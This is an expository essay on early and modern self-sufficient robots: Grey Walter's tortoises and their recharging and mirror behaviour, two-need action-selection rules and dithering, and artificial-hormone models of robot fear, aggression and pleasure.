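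The replicas are better evidence of the tortoises' behaviour than the photographs are. A team in Bristol built two in 1995, with Warren's help and some of his original parts, and UWE is confident that they behave as the originals did. Because they are copies of the 1951 machines with modern motors, they cannot show how often Elmer and Elsie got stuck or broke down. But they support Walter's main claim that two valves can produce varied, persistent, goal-directed behaviour.

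### Hunger as a loss of gain

The tortoises' amplifiers lost gain, the factor by which they enlarged a signal, as the batteries ran down, and Walter made use of this fault. He built a hutch with a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger inside. As Holland explains the scheme, a charged tortoise would approach the hutch, then turn away under pattern N because the lamp was too bright. When the battery was low, the weakened first valve could no longer release relay 1, so the robot would run up to the lamp and into the charger. The charger disabled the motors until the battery was full. The lamp would then be too bright again, and the tortoise would leave.

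Suppose relay 1 opens when the lamp's brightness multiplied by the first valve's gain reaches a fixed threshold. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so the distance at which the tortoise turns away varies with the square root of the gain. A tortoise that turns away at two feet when fully charged would turn away at one foot when the gain has dropped to a quarter of its original value. Once that distance is small enough, the tortoise can reach the charger.

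But the same drop makes the hutch harder to find. Relay 2 depends on both valves. If each valve's gain falls to a quarter, their combined gain falls to a sixteenth, and the range at which the lamp attracts the robot shrinks to a quarter, say from twelve feet to three. Real valves and relays behave less predictably than this, but the calculation shows a weakness in the plan, since the tortoise would become able to enter the hutch just as it was losing the ability to detect it from a distance.

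Walter's tortoise has no drive like those in later robots, because it has no set point from which to measure a deficit. No separate part of the circuit represents the battery's charge. The behaviour that Walter's readers would call hunger is a side effect of the amplifier working less well as the charge falls.

A fully charged tortoise would therefore go into the hutch as though it were starving if its first valve were weak or if someone fitted a dimmer lamp. A depleted tortoise would approach any lamp of the right brightness, whether or not there was a charger beside it. An experimenter couldn't remove the hunger signal to see how much of the behaviour it organises, because the signal and the controller are the same two valves. A low battery changes how the robot responds to light but has little effect on how it explores or deals with obstacles.

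The tortoise has something physical at stake, because a flat battery stops both its motors and its valves. If the whole recharging cycle ran as planned, it would be regulation, because low charge would lead to behaviour that restored the charge. The loop would pass through the lamp, the floor and the charger, without needing a part to measure energy.

### Did a tortoise ever recharge itself?

Holland found no record that the recharging cycle ever ran with complete success. Walter conceded in *The Living Brain* (1953) that the arrangement was far from perfect. He wrote that, left to themselves, "a majority of the creatures would perish by the wayside", having used up their energy searching for light or struggling with obstacles and one another. The lamp then set fire to the hutch, and the replacement hutch had a lamp but never got a new charger.

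A BBC newsreel from 1950 shows Elsie heading straight for the hutch while the commentary explains that the robot goes home to charge when its batteries run low. A tortoise under pattern P doesn't travel in a straight line, and Holland thinks someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the shot. Two of the candle photographs are more convincing because they show Elsie entering the hutch from the right and from the left, but a trail of candlelight can't show how full the battery was. Evidence of the complete cycle would also have to show a charged tortoise staying out, and a depleted one recharging and then leaving again.

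Popular accounts usually don't distinguish the tortoises' design from their recorded behavior. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* states that the robots' system directed them to visit a hutch to recharge, and a Carnegie Mellon caption says they danced near the lighted hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in. Both describe the design correctly, but they claim more about what Elmer and Elsie did than the surviving records support.

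### The mirror dance

Walter had fitted the headlamp to show what the circuit was doing. It went out whenever relay 2 closed, because the driving motor then drew its current directly and bypassed the lamp. In a later account, quoted in Rettschlag's *Maschinenverhalten. Die kybernetischen Schildkröten von Grey Walter* (2025), Walter said that one of the tortoises wandered into the entrance hall of his house one evening, where a mirror happened to be leaning against the wall. He heard a strange squeal, went to see what was wrong, and found the robot jerking about in front of the glass.

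The circuit explains why something like this should happen. When the photocell turns to the headlamp's reflection, relay 2 closes and the headlamp goes out. This removes the reflection, so relay 2 opens and the headlamp comes on again. If the photocell is still facing the mirror, the cycle repeats. An electric bell works similarly, because the current pulls the striker away from the contact that supplies the current.

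In *The Living Brain* Walter described the tortoise in front of its own reflection as "flickering, twittering, and jigging like a clumsy Narcissus". He argued that a biologist might accept such behaviour in an animal as evidence of some self-awareness, because the movement was specific to the robot's own reflection. A manuscript that Holland tentatively attributes to Walter says that this dance appears "always and only" in that situation, and suggests that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's own effect on the environment.

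Even if the dance occurs always and only in front of a mirror, so that an observer who sees it can infer that a mirror is there, it doesn't follow that anything in the robot registers the mirror. The photocell's signal varies only with the amount of light, and nothing in the circuit marks some of that light as the robot's own. A person could produce the same flicker without a mirror by standing in front of a tortoise with a torch, switching it off whenever the headlamp went out and on when the headlamp came back. Two tortoises that meet head-on also produce a similar flicker, because each one's headlamp attracts the other and each switches off its own. Walter considered that pattern distinctive too, but it comes from the same few parts. The robot affects its surroundings and responds to the effect, as the manuscript's suggestion requires, but it has no way to treat that effect differently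 from a lamp that someone else is switching on and off.

It is also somewhat unclear how the dance looked and whether it was ever caught on camera. The drawing in Walter's 1950 article shows an irregular tangle, but the surviving photograph shows Elsie moving back and forth along a mirror in a regular zigzag. The robot in the photograph is carrying a candle, which is far brighter than the headlamp and does not go out when relay 2 closes. A metal screen seems to have kept the candle's direct light off the photocell, but it couldn't block the reflection. The candle was certainly bright enough to affect the robot's movement, because the caption to another photograph describes Elsie chasing the candle's reflection in a polished fire-screen. Holland thinks the mirror photograph most likely shows the robot approaching the reflected candle, bumping into the glass, backing off and approaching again.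 This behavior would be patterns P and O and would not require the headlamp.

*Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, a page on a website about early robots, points out that Walter nevertheless used the picture to illustrate the dance in a 1954 talk. It adds that when its author visited the replicas in Bristol in 2009, someone there remarked that they could not satisfactorily reproduce the behaviour. This remark is second-hand and gives no details of what the team tried. One would still expect the circuit to produce a flicker in front of a mirror, but the only evidence for the Narcissus performance is Walter's own account.

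### CORA and the police whistle

The tortoises could not learn. Walter's list of the qualities a model animal should have included foresight, memory, learning and forgetting, and for these he needed another circuit, the Conditioned Reflex Analogue, or CORA. He based it on Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs, which salivated at the sound of a bell once they had heard it often enough at feeding time. The Science Museum Group dates the CORA in its collection, which Warren built, to about 1953, but Walter was already describing a learning tortoise in 1951.

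CORA added a microphone and a form of memory. In one trial, which Rettschlag recounts, a tortoise had to get round a stool to reach its hutch. Walter blew a police whistle and kicked the robot, and after about a dozen repetitions the whistle alone set off the avoidance that the kick had produced. He then took the stool away and blew the whistle, and the robot steered round the place where the stool had been. The association faded unless he renewed it periodically. In Hull's theory, a response grew stronger when it coincided with a fall in a drive. CORA's learning didn't depend on the robot's needs, only on two signals occurring together often enough.

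Walter also tried to teach a tortoise that one note of the whistle meant an obstacle and the other meant food. The training went wrong, and the robot retreated to a dark part of the room and stopped responding. Walter said it was sulking. He treated such "neuroses" by cutting out the added circuit or switching the machine off and on again, and compared the two remedies to brain surgery and shock therapy, both of which British psychiatrists were then using on patients.

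### Why people called the tortoises neurotic

The psychological descriptions may be older than the robots. *M. speculatrix*, a collection of early press reports, reproduces a *Daily Express* story of 25 February 1948 announcing that Walter had built a robot tortoise. According to the story, it liked women, disliked men, recognised voices, came when called, and turned neurotic and sulky for days if anyone teased it. If UWE's dates are right, Walter had not yet started building Elmer. Once built, Elmer could respond to light and touch but had no microphone, so it could not recognise voices. Walter also described his plans on the radio in 1948, imagining a machine that would come out from under the sofa in the evening and nestle against its owner's leg.

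People continued to describe the robots as living things after they were built. TIME's *Science* column called them "happy beasties". Scientific American's summary of Walter's 1950 article said that they exhibited "free will", in quotation marks. The French science writer Pierre de Latil visited Bristol on a day when Elsie's circuit was adjusted too finely, so the robot ran back and forth looking for the right level of light and soon drained its batteries. De Latil attributed this to a "very feminine mood". Elmer, which hardly moved, struck him as stable and bourgeois. Rettschlag reads these descriptions as projections of the period's ideas about men and women. She also points out that much of the lifelike behaviour in the films came from people, who repositioned the robots, moved the lamps and supplied the commentary.

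Walter and his institute did the same in their captions. One caption describes Elmer and Elsie circling each other in a kind of minuet until someone turns on the light in the hutch, and their cooperation collapses into "ruthless competition" for food. Both robots carried candles, and Holland thinks the candles were probably at least partly responsible for the minuet. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, whom Rettschlag quotes, found the idea of a society of tortoises comic. He said that such a machine could desire only its source of energy, and that if they all head for the same spot, they are bound to collide.

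Walter had a serious reason for using words like these. In a 1963 radio talk he argued that if free will is more than what happens inside a tortoise, it can't be defined as the ability to choose between two equal alternatives, because a tortoise can do that. The machine is a counterexample to a loose definition, whether or not one believes it has a will. The same argument applies to hunger. If being hungry means only that low reserves make a creature approach food it avoids when full, then Elsie was built to be hungry, and her hunger consisted of a weak valve. Most people would say that hunger involves more than this, so they have to add a condition to the definition that the tortoise's circuit doesn't meet.

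## Robots that must balance two needs to keep running

Walter's tortoises needed only electricity, so they never had to put off one need to attend to another. The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot that did, the "Solitary Fungus Eater", which Pfeifer (1994) dates to 1961. It mines alone on a distant planet and must find fungus for fuel. Mining takes time away from gathering fungus, so the robot must keep deciding which to do next.

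Toda did not build his Fungus Eater. *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) describes it as a wake-up call for psychologists that also influenced roboticists, giving them the idea of studying a whole creature that looks after itself. Pfeifer called his own machines the "New Fungus Eaters" and used them to argue for a different approach to emotion. But Wawerla and Vaughan thought that, nearly half a century later, roboticists had solved Toda's problem only in the trivial way, by making a robot refuel whenever its energy drops below a fixed threshold.

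### Working for electricity in Brussels

In the 1990s Luc Steels, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, devised an arena in which robots had to work for their electricity. Steels's *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* describes a charging station under a blue light and several boxes with yellow lamps inside. The lamps drew on the same supply as the station, so little current remained for a robot when they were all fully on. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking against its box, but the lamp slowly brightened again. Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem* calls this a working task "paid in energy".

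The controller ran every behaviour all the time instead of choosing between charging and knocking, and each behaviour contributed to the speeds of the two wheels. One contribution steered the robot toward blue light, and the program multiplied it by the robot's energy debt, so the pull toward the station grew as the battery emptied. Another steered the robot toward yellow light, and its multiplier rose when the robot was short of energy and the station had little energy to supply.

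These sums produced some useful behaviour without a separate program. A robot near a lit box drove into it and backed away when its bumper touched something. The yellow light then attracted it back in, and this repeated until the lamp was too dim to attract it. A charging robot stood still because the incoming current cancelled its forward speed. As the battery filled, the current fell and the robot rolled away. It also rolled away if the lamps took too much of the current.

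Steels reports that his team built the complete arena and got all of these behaviours running on Lego prototypes. A sturdier version, meant to run for days, was still under construction. The robots were also meant to cooperate. One would charge while another dimmed the lamps, and a robot could ask for its turn by sound. Steels writes that they had implemented some of this signalling, but he left the details to another paper. A later version added an immobile camera, the "head", which could not reach the charger and so depended on cooperation.

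Steels published few measurements. He shows traces of a robot avoiding obstacles, zigzagging toward the station and parking in it, but gives no survival times and no comparison with robots that lacked the two multipliers. He says that the team arranged the arena so that one robot could not survive alone, but also that the system works with one robot as well as two. Presumably "works" means that the behaviours ran, since a robot that could keep itself going alone would not have been forced to cooperate.

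### Food, water and a rule for choosing

In Steels's arena, both activities helped keep the same battery charged. The two-resource problem adds a second internal quantity. A robot needs two things found only in different places, and it dies if either runs out. The problem simplifies the situation Tyrrell (1993) describes for a zebra, which may want to graze, walk to a water hole or stand still because a predator is nearby.

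The simplest rule is to attend to the largest deficit. Suppose a robot has a deficit of 0.6 for food and 0.5 for water, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this rule it goes looking for food, even if it is standing next to the water.

McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, studied a simple rule based on both deficit and cue. A cue is the strength of the signal from a resource, such as how large it looks to the robot's camera. According to Wawerla and Vaughan's summary, such a rule can solve a two-resource problem. For example, if the deficits are 0.6 for food and 0.5 for water, and the cues are 0.2 and 0.9, multiplying each deficit by its cue gives 0.12 for food and 0.45 for water, so the robot drinks. This seems sensible, because the robot needs food only slightly more than water and the water is much closer.

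The product has an obvious flaw, though. When no food is in sight, the food cue is zero and so is the product, so a starving robot has no tendency to look for food. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, avoided this by adding the deficit back in:

motivation = deficit + (deficit × α × cue)

With no cue, the motivation equals the deficit, so the robot still searches. α sets how much a visible resource adds to the motivation. In the example above, an α of 0.1 gives a motivation of 0.612 for food and 0.545 for water, so the robot goes for the food. An α of 0.35 gives 0.642 for food and 0.658 for water, so the robot drinks. The choice switches from food to water at an α of about 0.3.

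### Dithering

A robot that follows the largest-deficit rule can die even with plenty of food and water within reach. At the rates Lewis and Cañamero used, deficits on a scale of 0 to 100 grow by 0.4 a second, and each mouthful takes 10 off one of them. If the trip between food and water takes 20 seconds, it adds 8 to both deficits.

The robot starts beside the food with deficits of 50 for food and 49 for water. One mouthful reduces the food deficit to 40, so water is now the greater need, and the robot leaves. It reaches the water with deficits of 48 for food and 57 for water. One drink reduces the water deficit to 47, so it goes back to the food. Every round trip takes 20 off the combined deficit and adds 32. After about five and a half minutes and 17 mouthfuls, the robot dies of thirst on its way to the water. If it took two mouthfuls at each stop, every round trip would take off 40 and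 still add only 32, and the robot would recover.

Roboticists say an agent is dithering when it satisfies one need just enough to make another seem more important. Bryson (2008), in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection*, describes this as a lack of persistence and proposes a latch, which consists of two thresholds and a single bit of memory. Hunger might switch on when the food deficit reaches 60 and switch off only when it has fallen to 20. Between those levels, the bit records whether the agent is already eating, and if so, the agent continues. In Bryson's simulations, monkeys with latched drives alternated smoothly between grooming one another and wandering off to explore. A latch does not determine which need to meet when both are switched on, so her programs also put the needs in a fixed order of priority.

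Multiplying by the cue also reduces dithering, because the resource in front of the robot gives a stronger cue than the other one. With a cue of 0.9 for the food beside it and 0.2 for distant water, a robot that uses only the product of deficit and cue keeps eating until its food deficit is less than two-ninths of its water deficit. If the water is out of sight, the robot eats until it is full, however thirsty it is. Wawerla and Vaughan object that a cue-and-deficit rule cannot account for what a robot loses by switching, since it reacts only to the present. The rule has no term for the length of the journey, so the robot's persistence may not suit the distance between the food and the water.

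### Scoring a robot's life

Lewis and Cañamero distinguish two kinds of behaviour that depart from the largest-deficit rule. A robot is persistent when it keeps serving a need that is no longer its largest, and opportunistic when it starts serving a need that is not its largest. They count failed attempts as well as successful ones, because a robot that walks toward a drink and never reaches it has still used time.

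Researchers can judge whether these habits are good for a robot by its survival time, but when all the robots last until the end of the trial, they need another score, such as average comfort. If each deficit runs from 0 to 100, the robot's comfort at any moment is 100 minus the average deficit. With an ordinary average, a robot with deficits of 100 and 0 has a comfort of 50 even though it is dead. Lewis and Cañamero therefore prefer the geometric mean, which for two needs is the square root of (100 − first deficit) × (100 − second deficit). The dead robot then scores 0. A robot with deficits of 98 and 2 scores 14, and one with two deficits of 50 scores 50. Lewis and Cañamero measure balance between needs by the variance of the deficits, which grows as the deficits move apart.

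They tried the rule on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in a walled arena two metres square. Red balls served as food and green balls as drink, and the robot's energy and hydration were numbers in its program. A robot that began with both deficits at 20 and found nothing would "die" in 3 minutes 20 seconds. When the balls were easy to see, the robot survived all its six-minute runs, and its comfort rose as they increased α. They then put a box in the middle of the arena, with food on one side and drink on the other, and ran the robot ten times at each setting. Discomfort in the table is 100 minus the geometric comfort, and a dead robot counts as 100 for the rest of its run.

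| α | Deaths in ten runs | Mean discomfort | Mean variance of deficits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 65.7 | 44.9 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 52.8 | 146.9 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 50.6 | 192.4 |

At the lowest setting, the robot had the best balance but nearly always died. It left each resource before making up for the walk around the box, so its deficits rose together, as in the dithering example. Balance alone is therefore a poor score.

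The highest setting gave the least discomfort, but the robot died in four of ten runs, compared with two of ten at the middle setting. Lewis and Cañamero explain that death depends only on the larger deficit, and a robot that pays a lot of attention to whatever is in view spends more time reducing the smaller one. They call this a kind of risk-taking. The explanation is plausible, but with so few runs, the difference between two and four deaths could easily be chance. The nine deaths at the lowest setting are much harder to explain that way.

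A higher fixed α also makes the robot stay longer at a meal, but in the arena with the box it made the robot more easily distracted on the way to one. Lewis and Cañamero partly separated these effects with a simulated hormone that raised α just after the robot had eaten or drunk.

### Charging in the heat

In the Nao's arena, eating made the robot thirstier only because it took time. Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, tested needs that conflict more directly. They gave a small physical robot a charge level and a temperature, both raised by the same red lamp. The robot failed if its charge ran out or if it overheated. They simulated both quantities, partly because letting the real battery run flat might have lost the records.

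With the first settings, the robot never lasted as long as two and a half minutes, so the team made it heat and charge more slowly and cool faster. In the final version, charge rose by 0.3 at each step in the charging area and otherwise fell by 0.1, while temperature rose by 1.3 in the heat and otherwise fell by 0.8. To last indefinitely at those rates, the robot must spend at least a quarter of its time charging and no more than about 38 per cent in the heat.

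The team compared two ways of deciding which need the robot should act on. One used fixed thresholds, signalling a need when charge dropped below 2.5 or temperature rose above 25. The other simulated a flock of agents moving between two points, one for each need. As a need became more urgent, its point attracted the flock more strongly, and the robot acted on whichever need had drawn enough of the flock. Each run lasted up to 29 minutes, the longest the camera could record. The robot with the flock failed in 1 of 13 runs, compared with 6 of 13 for the robot with thresholds.

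The flock probably helped because it does not turn round at every small change in charge or temperature. Each simulated agent aims for a spot ahead of it, in the direction its neighbours are already heading. The experiment did not test this feature separately, and it tried only one pair of thresholds. A latch like Bryson's, which is much simpler, might have worked as well.

### When running flat is the right choice

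These scores are all based on the assumption that a robot ought to survive. Wawerla and Vaughan point out that a working robot's owner wants the work, and values the robot's survival only as a means to that work. They analysed a robot that travels between a charger and a work site, doing work that is worth less the later it is done, as in a search for trapped miners.

Suppose the first shift is worth R, and work keeps a fraction d of its value after each full cycle of working, travelling and charging. The second shift is then worth Rd, the third Rd², and all the shifts after the first add up to R × d/(1 − d). If work loses half its value each cycle, these later shifts are together worth as much as the first. If it loses nine-tenths, they are worth only a ninth as much as the first. The robot can give up the later shifts and use the energy it would need to return to the charger for extra work.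 When that extra work is worth more than all the later shifts, the best policy is to work until the battery is flat and never recharge.

A robot that followed the policy would stop regulating its charge once doing so no longer paid its owner, which is not how any animal's hunger works. Toda's miner might also stop regulating its energy if its employers wanted the ore urgently enough.

### What a common currency explains

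Thirst and hunger have no natural common scale, and neither do battery charge and heat. A controller can still choose between them by using a rule such as deficit times cue to give each need a comparable score. Some theorists think that affect provides the common scale in animals. Lewis and Cañamero cite the physiologist Michel Cabanac among those who hold that pleasure signals that a stimulus is beneficial. If eating and drinking each vary in how pleasant they are, an animal can compare them on that basis.

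This would give feeling a use in creatures that have it. The Nao compared its needs by sorting its scores for hunger and thirst eight times a second. Its designers had made the scores comparable in advance: both ran from 0 to 100, drained at the same speed and recovered by 10 with each mouthful. Like Hull's theorems, the sorting works without any assumption about feeling, so the robot's choices do not show that the comparison involves feeling.

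A robot's choices between two needs do not show that it compares them in a common currency, which is a difficulty for anyone who treats such trade-offs as evidence of sentience. Steels's robots left the charger to knock at the lamps and came back when their batteries were low. People who did not know the design thought the robots were cooperating, but the program never ranked charging against knocking. It combined the two drives only by adding numbers from each to the speed of each motor.

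## Artificial hormones and robot moods

A robot that ranks its needs by current deficits and cues stops responding to a predator as soon as its sensor stops detecting it, although the predator is probably still nearby. Some designers dealt with this by adding an artificial hormone, a slowly decaying internal signal that changes many parts of the controller at once. The drives still react quickly to events, but the hormone changes how strongly they react for some time afterwards, much as a bad mood makes a person overreact to small annoyances.

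In the simplest version, the program updates the hormone's concentration at every time step:

concentration at next step = decay factor × concentration now + release

Suppose the decay factor is 0.9 and the release stops when the concentration is 100. The concentration falls to 90, then 81, then about 73, and halves in about 6.6 steps. With a decay factor of 0.98, halving takes about 34 steps. Under a steady release, the concentration levels off because the amount lost at each step grows with the concentration. It settles at the release per step divided by (1 − decay factor), which is ten times the release when the factor is 0.9. The concentration therefore depends on how long recent events lasted as well as how strong they were.

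A designer can use the hormone's concentration to multiply the attraction of a visible resource, add to the perceived size of a deficit, or scale the weights of a neural network. A latch like Bryson's also stores information about the past, but only one bit for one drive.

Cañamero relates her group's hormone models to a theory by the neuroscientist Jean-Marc Fellous. Fellous views emotions as patterns of neuromodulation, in which chemicals change how networks of neurons respond. Neural activity lasts milliseconds, but neuromodulation can last far longer, which would partly explain why an emotion outlasts its cause. He advised roboticists to give emotions their own dynamics over time rather than build them as separate modules that calculate a value.

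### A creature with too much anger

Cañamero's first hormonal model was a simulation. *Modeling Motivations and Emotions as a Basis for Intelligent Behavior* (1997) describes a creature conceived as a newborn, whose behaviour depends heavily on bodily needs and basic emotions. It lives in Gridland, a two-dimensional world with resources, obstacles, friendly creatures of its own kind and enemies that can injure or kill it.

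The creature's emotions acted by releasing hormones. Some hormones excited or inhibited the whole system, while others affected only particular receptors, so an emotion could change both the creature's bodily variables and its perception. Cañamero gave each emotion a function, following the psychologist Nico Frijda, who saw emotions as ways of changing how one relates to one's surroundings. In his account, anger blocks influences from outside, fear protects against them, and sadness stops or delays an activity one is not ready for.

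In the right amount and context, an emotion helped the creature keep its variables within limits. But too much anger could make it bump into things and hurt itself. The anger could also disturb the neural network that recognised objects, so that the creature interacted with the wrong one.

Cañamero later pointed out that she had decided in advance what would trigger each emotion and what effects it would have. This design therefore could not show how emotion-like behaviour might arise as a side effect of something else, or how simple a mechanism could produce it. The creature also had so many interacting parts that it was hard to trace any behaviour to one of them. The robots that followed had one or two hormones and much simpler controllers.

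### Timidity as a multiplier

Neal and Timmis (2003), in *Timidity*, added an artificial hormone to a wheeled robot that wandered around a laboratory. Sixteen sonar sensors fed a small neural network, which set the speeds of the two wheels. Neal and Timmis had chosen the network's weights by hand so that the robot turned away from obstacles, but it sometimes hit them in crowded places. More cautious weights would have prevented this, but they would also have kept the robot away from walls everywhere, a drawback in a robot that cleans floors or makes maps.

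They therefore added an artificial gland, which released more hormone the more strongly nearby objects stimulated the sonars. An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds up the results. In their version, hormones scale every term in the sum:

u = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ × Πⱼ (cⱼ × Sᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ)

Π means the terms for all the hormones are multiplied together. For hormone j, cⱼ is the concentration, Sᵢⱼ is the sensitivity of connection i to the hormone, and Mᵢⱼ measures how well the hormone fits the receptor at that connection, with 1 for a perfect fit. The neuron then converts u into an output between 0 and 1.

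The robot had one hormone, which fitted its receptors perfectly. If the sensitivity is also 1, the hormone simply multiplies each input. A sonar reading of 0.5 with a weight of 0.8 contributes 0.4, and with no other inputs the neuron's output is about 0.60. If the concentration rises from 1 to 3, the contribution becomes 1.2 and the output about 0.77. (If the concentration fell to zero, the equation would cut off every input, so a working controller needs some hormone at rest.)

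Neal and Timmis compared the original network with two hormonal versions, one with a fixed high hormone level and one with a varying level. They ran each version five times for 22 minutes. Their results, published in *Perception and Emotion Based Reasoning*, a 2003 special issue of *Informatica*, include a measure of exposure to obstacles. This measure is the sum of the most active sensor's readings over the run. Each reading is 1 minus the distance to the obstacle in metres, or zero if the obstacle is more than a metre away.

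| Hormone | Mean exposure | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,972 | 7,435 to 14,421 |
| Fixed | 3,537 | 2,514 to 4,495 |
| Varying | 4,786 | 4,509 to 5,066 |

Both robots with a hormone spent much less time close to obstacles than the robot without one. The robot with a fixed hormone level spent the least, but minimising that time was not the only aim. In a sample approach to a wall, the robot with a varying level came about as close as the robot without the hormone, then retreated much faster. In a corridor, its path covered about a metre of the width, compared with about 70 centimetres for the robot with the fixed level.

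This is good evidence that a robot can combine close approaches with quick retreats if its multiplier changes with circumstances, although the details come from single runs. To show that the multiplier has to decay slowly, Neal and Timmis would have needed a fourth controller whose multiplier rose and fell instantly with the sonar readings.

The slow decay was easier to see in an informal trial. When someone blocked the sensors at close range, the robot turned round as if looking for a way out, then moved faster and faster until it was spinning on the spot at full speed. Once released, it drove off erratically and swerved violently away from anyone who followed. It took a couple of minutes to settle down, and onlookers felt sorry for it and asked the experimenters to leave it alone.

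### Rivals and predators

Avila-García and Cañamero (2005), in *Hormonal Modulation of Perception in Motivation-Based Action Selection Architectures*, used hormones to adapt the controller of the Lego robots that "fed" on light and dark patches of floor. A single robot managed easily with the original controller, but two robots running it often "died" when they shared the arena. One would occupy the patch the other needed, or push the other robot off it. A robot might also go on consuming the resource it needed less until the other variable reached its lethal limit.

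The researchers did not program the robots to fight or flee. They gave each one a hormone whose concentration was the sum of its risk of death and the strength of its signal from the rival. As the hormone rose, it lowered α, the weight that the motivation rule gives to a visible resource:

α = 1 − concentration, with a minimum of zero

The formula printed in the symposium's proceedings, SSAISB's *Agents that Want and Like* (2005), takes the smaller of the two values, but the text makes sense only if it takes the larger. When α is zero, only the deficits count, so a robot close to death no longer stopped at whatever resource it was crossing. If a robot faced its rival and was in little danger, the hormone also made the program ignore the bumpers, so the robot no longer backed away on contact.

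A robot consuming a resource would now leave it and drive straight at the approaching rival. If the robot's risk of death was low, it kept pushing. Otherwise it turned away on contact. Avila-García and Cañamero wrote that an observer could interpret the pushing as aggression and the turning away as fear. In an earlier version, the robots could detect each other only by touch, so they sometimes pushed against walls too. A robot stuck in a corner could go on pushing until it "died", which Cañamero compares with misdirected anger in animals.

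The 2005 paper covers 16 runs of about five minutes each. It reports that robots with the hormone kept their variables within limits better than robots without it, but it gives no death counts and refers readers to a 2004 paper for the measurements. In a later review, Cañamero wrote that the hormone greatly improved survival, also without giving figures.

In the second experiment, the robot that could heal in a nest was the prey. A predator robot chased it and damaged it by bumping into it. With the original controller, the prey headed for the nest only after an attack, and by then it could rarely escape a predator that moved as fast as it did. Making the prey flee faster did not solve the problem, because its only sensor for the predator faced forwards and so seldom detected it.

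Here the hormone added to the damage that the prey perceived. Detecting the predator released it, and its concentration, which could not exceed 100, decayed by a factor of 0.98 at each step:

perceived damage = actual damage + 0.005 × concentration

At a hormone concentration of 100, an undamaged robot had a perceived damage of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step took 260 milliseconds, so this perceived damage halved in about nine seconds. If the robot also had an energy deficit of 0.25, it would prioritize the nest over food for about nine seconds after losing sight of the predator. This estimate ignores cues and any further hunger.

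The prey with the hormone spent significantly more time looking for the nest and recovering in it, and it more often broke off feeding or warming itself to go there. It also maintained its variables better overall. Biologists use "apprehension" to mean an animal's neglect of other activities when predators may be nearby, and Avila-García and Cañamero suggested that their hormone had a similar effect. Unlike Neal and Timmis's multiplier, this hormone clearly needed to decay slowly, since the robot had to keep responding to something it could no longer detect.

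### Pleasure with and without need

A hormone can also respond to things going well. Lewis and Cañamero used the common-sense definition of pleasure as liking, which in their robot meant a greater tendency to interact with the resources it perceived. They asked whether pleasure is useful only when it accompanies the satisfaction of a need. Most robot models, including an earlier one by Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013), had treated pleasure as a reward signal for learning. Lewis and Cañamero's Nao did not learn, and its pleasure changed only α.

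They compared three versions. In the first, satisfying a need released a pleasure hormone, and α was the hormone level divided by 100. In the second, α stayed fixed at 0.1, 0.35 or 0.6, which they likened to a constant background level of hormone, a drug or a pathological condition. In the third, eating or drinking released an additional, constant amount of hormone regardless of need, which they called purely hedonic pleasure.

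The program released the need-related hormone when a deficit began to fall faster or rise more slowly. A mouthful cut a deficit by 10 within half a second, which took the rate of change from roughly zero to −20 a second and released 16 units. The resting level was 10, so one mouthful raised α from 0.10 to 0.26, and the extra amount then halved every 3.3 seconds. If the robot had received energy in a steady stream, it would have released the hormone only at the start, because its deficit would have fallen at a constant rate after that.

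When food and drink were easy to find, the robot with the need-related hormone had a mean discomfort of 39.7. With α fixed, mean discomfort was 49.8 at the lowest value, 33.3 at the middle value and 27.1 at the highest, so the robot was more comfortable at either of the two higher fixed values than with the hormone.

The hormone changed the robot's behaviour in a way that no fixed setting had. The robot was about as persistent as with α fixed at 0.35, but only about as opportunistic as with α fixed at 0.1. This makes sense, because α was high only right after a mouthful.

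This combination should have suited the arena with a box between the food and the drink, but the robot with the need-related hormone died in half its runs there, compared with two of ten with α fixed at 0.35. There were too few runs to show that the hormone was worse than a fixed moderate level, but the results give no reason to think it was better.

In the last experiment, where one resource was scarcer than the other, Cañamero reports that extra hormone improved the robot's viability when it was released by consuming the scarce resource. Food and drink shared the same α, so pleasure from one also made the other more attractive. But the robot was usually nearest to the resource it had just consumed, so the extra hormone probably kept it at the scarce resource for longer. In that case, pleasure unrelated to need helped because the designers had tied it to a resource where staying longer was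 useful.

### Arousal and the senses

Cañamero's group also built robots whose general level of arousal rose when they met something new. In one study, a dog-like Aibo robot learned to recognise objects on a play mat. A person could lower its arousal quickly by stroking it or showing it a face. If nobody responded for a long time, its arousal fell by itself, but more slowly.

Later experiments with a Nao compared a "needy" robot, whose arousal dropped faster when someone comforted it, with an "independent" one, whose arousal stayed low for longer afterwards. The needy robot stopped more often and spent more time learning, while the independent robot explored for longer at a stretch. The needy robot needed almost constant company to make comparable progress. In a further version, comfort moved the robot's settings towards the needy profile and unanswered requests moved them towards the independent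 one. These changes affected how the robot responded to later comfort and could outlast any one episode of arousal.

Hickton, Lewis and Cañamero (2017), in *A Flexible Component-Based Robot Control Architecture for Hormonal Modulation of Behaviour*, proposed letting hormones adjust individual sensors and motors. They compared this to the pupil of the eye, which widens under stress and so helps an animal detect a threat before it has decided how to react. In the prey robot, by contrast, the hormone changed only how the program used the sensor's readings.

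Hickton and colleagues' design includes a map of recent sonar and infrared readings, each with a confidence value that falls as the reading gets older. A hormone would reduce confidence in the map, make the robot more sensitive to movement and speed up its motors. Low confidence would motivate the robot to look around. They expected the resulting behaviour to look like anxiety, but were still at an early stage of testing.

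### Does the word "fear" add anything?

Castro, Malfaz and Salichs (2014) write that Cañamero and Scheutz both hold that emotions do not in themselves make robots more intelligent, so researchers must show that emotions improve performance. Comparing robots with and without an artificial hormone is a fair way to do this, but if the hormone helps, the comparison shows only that changing the robot's parameters was useful.

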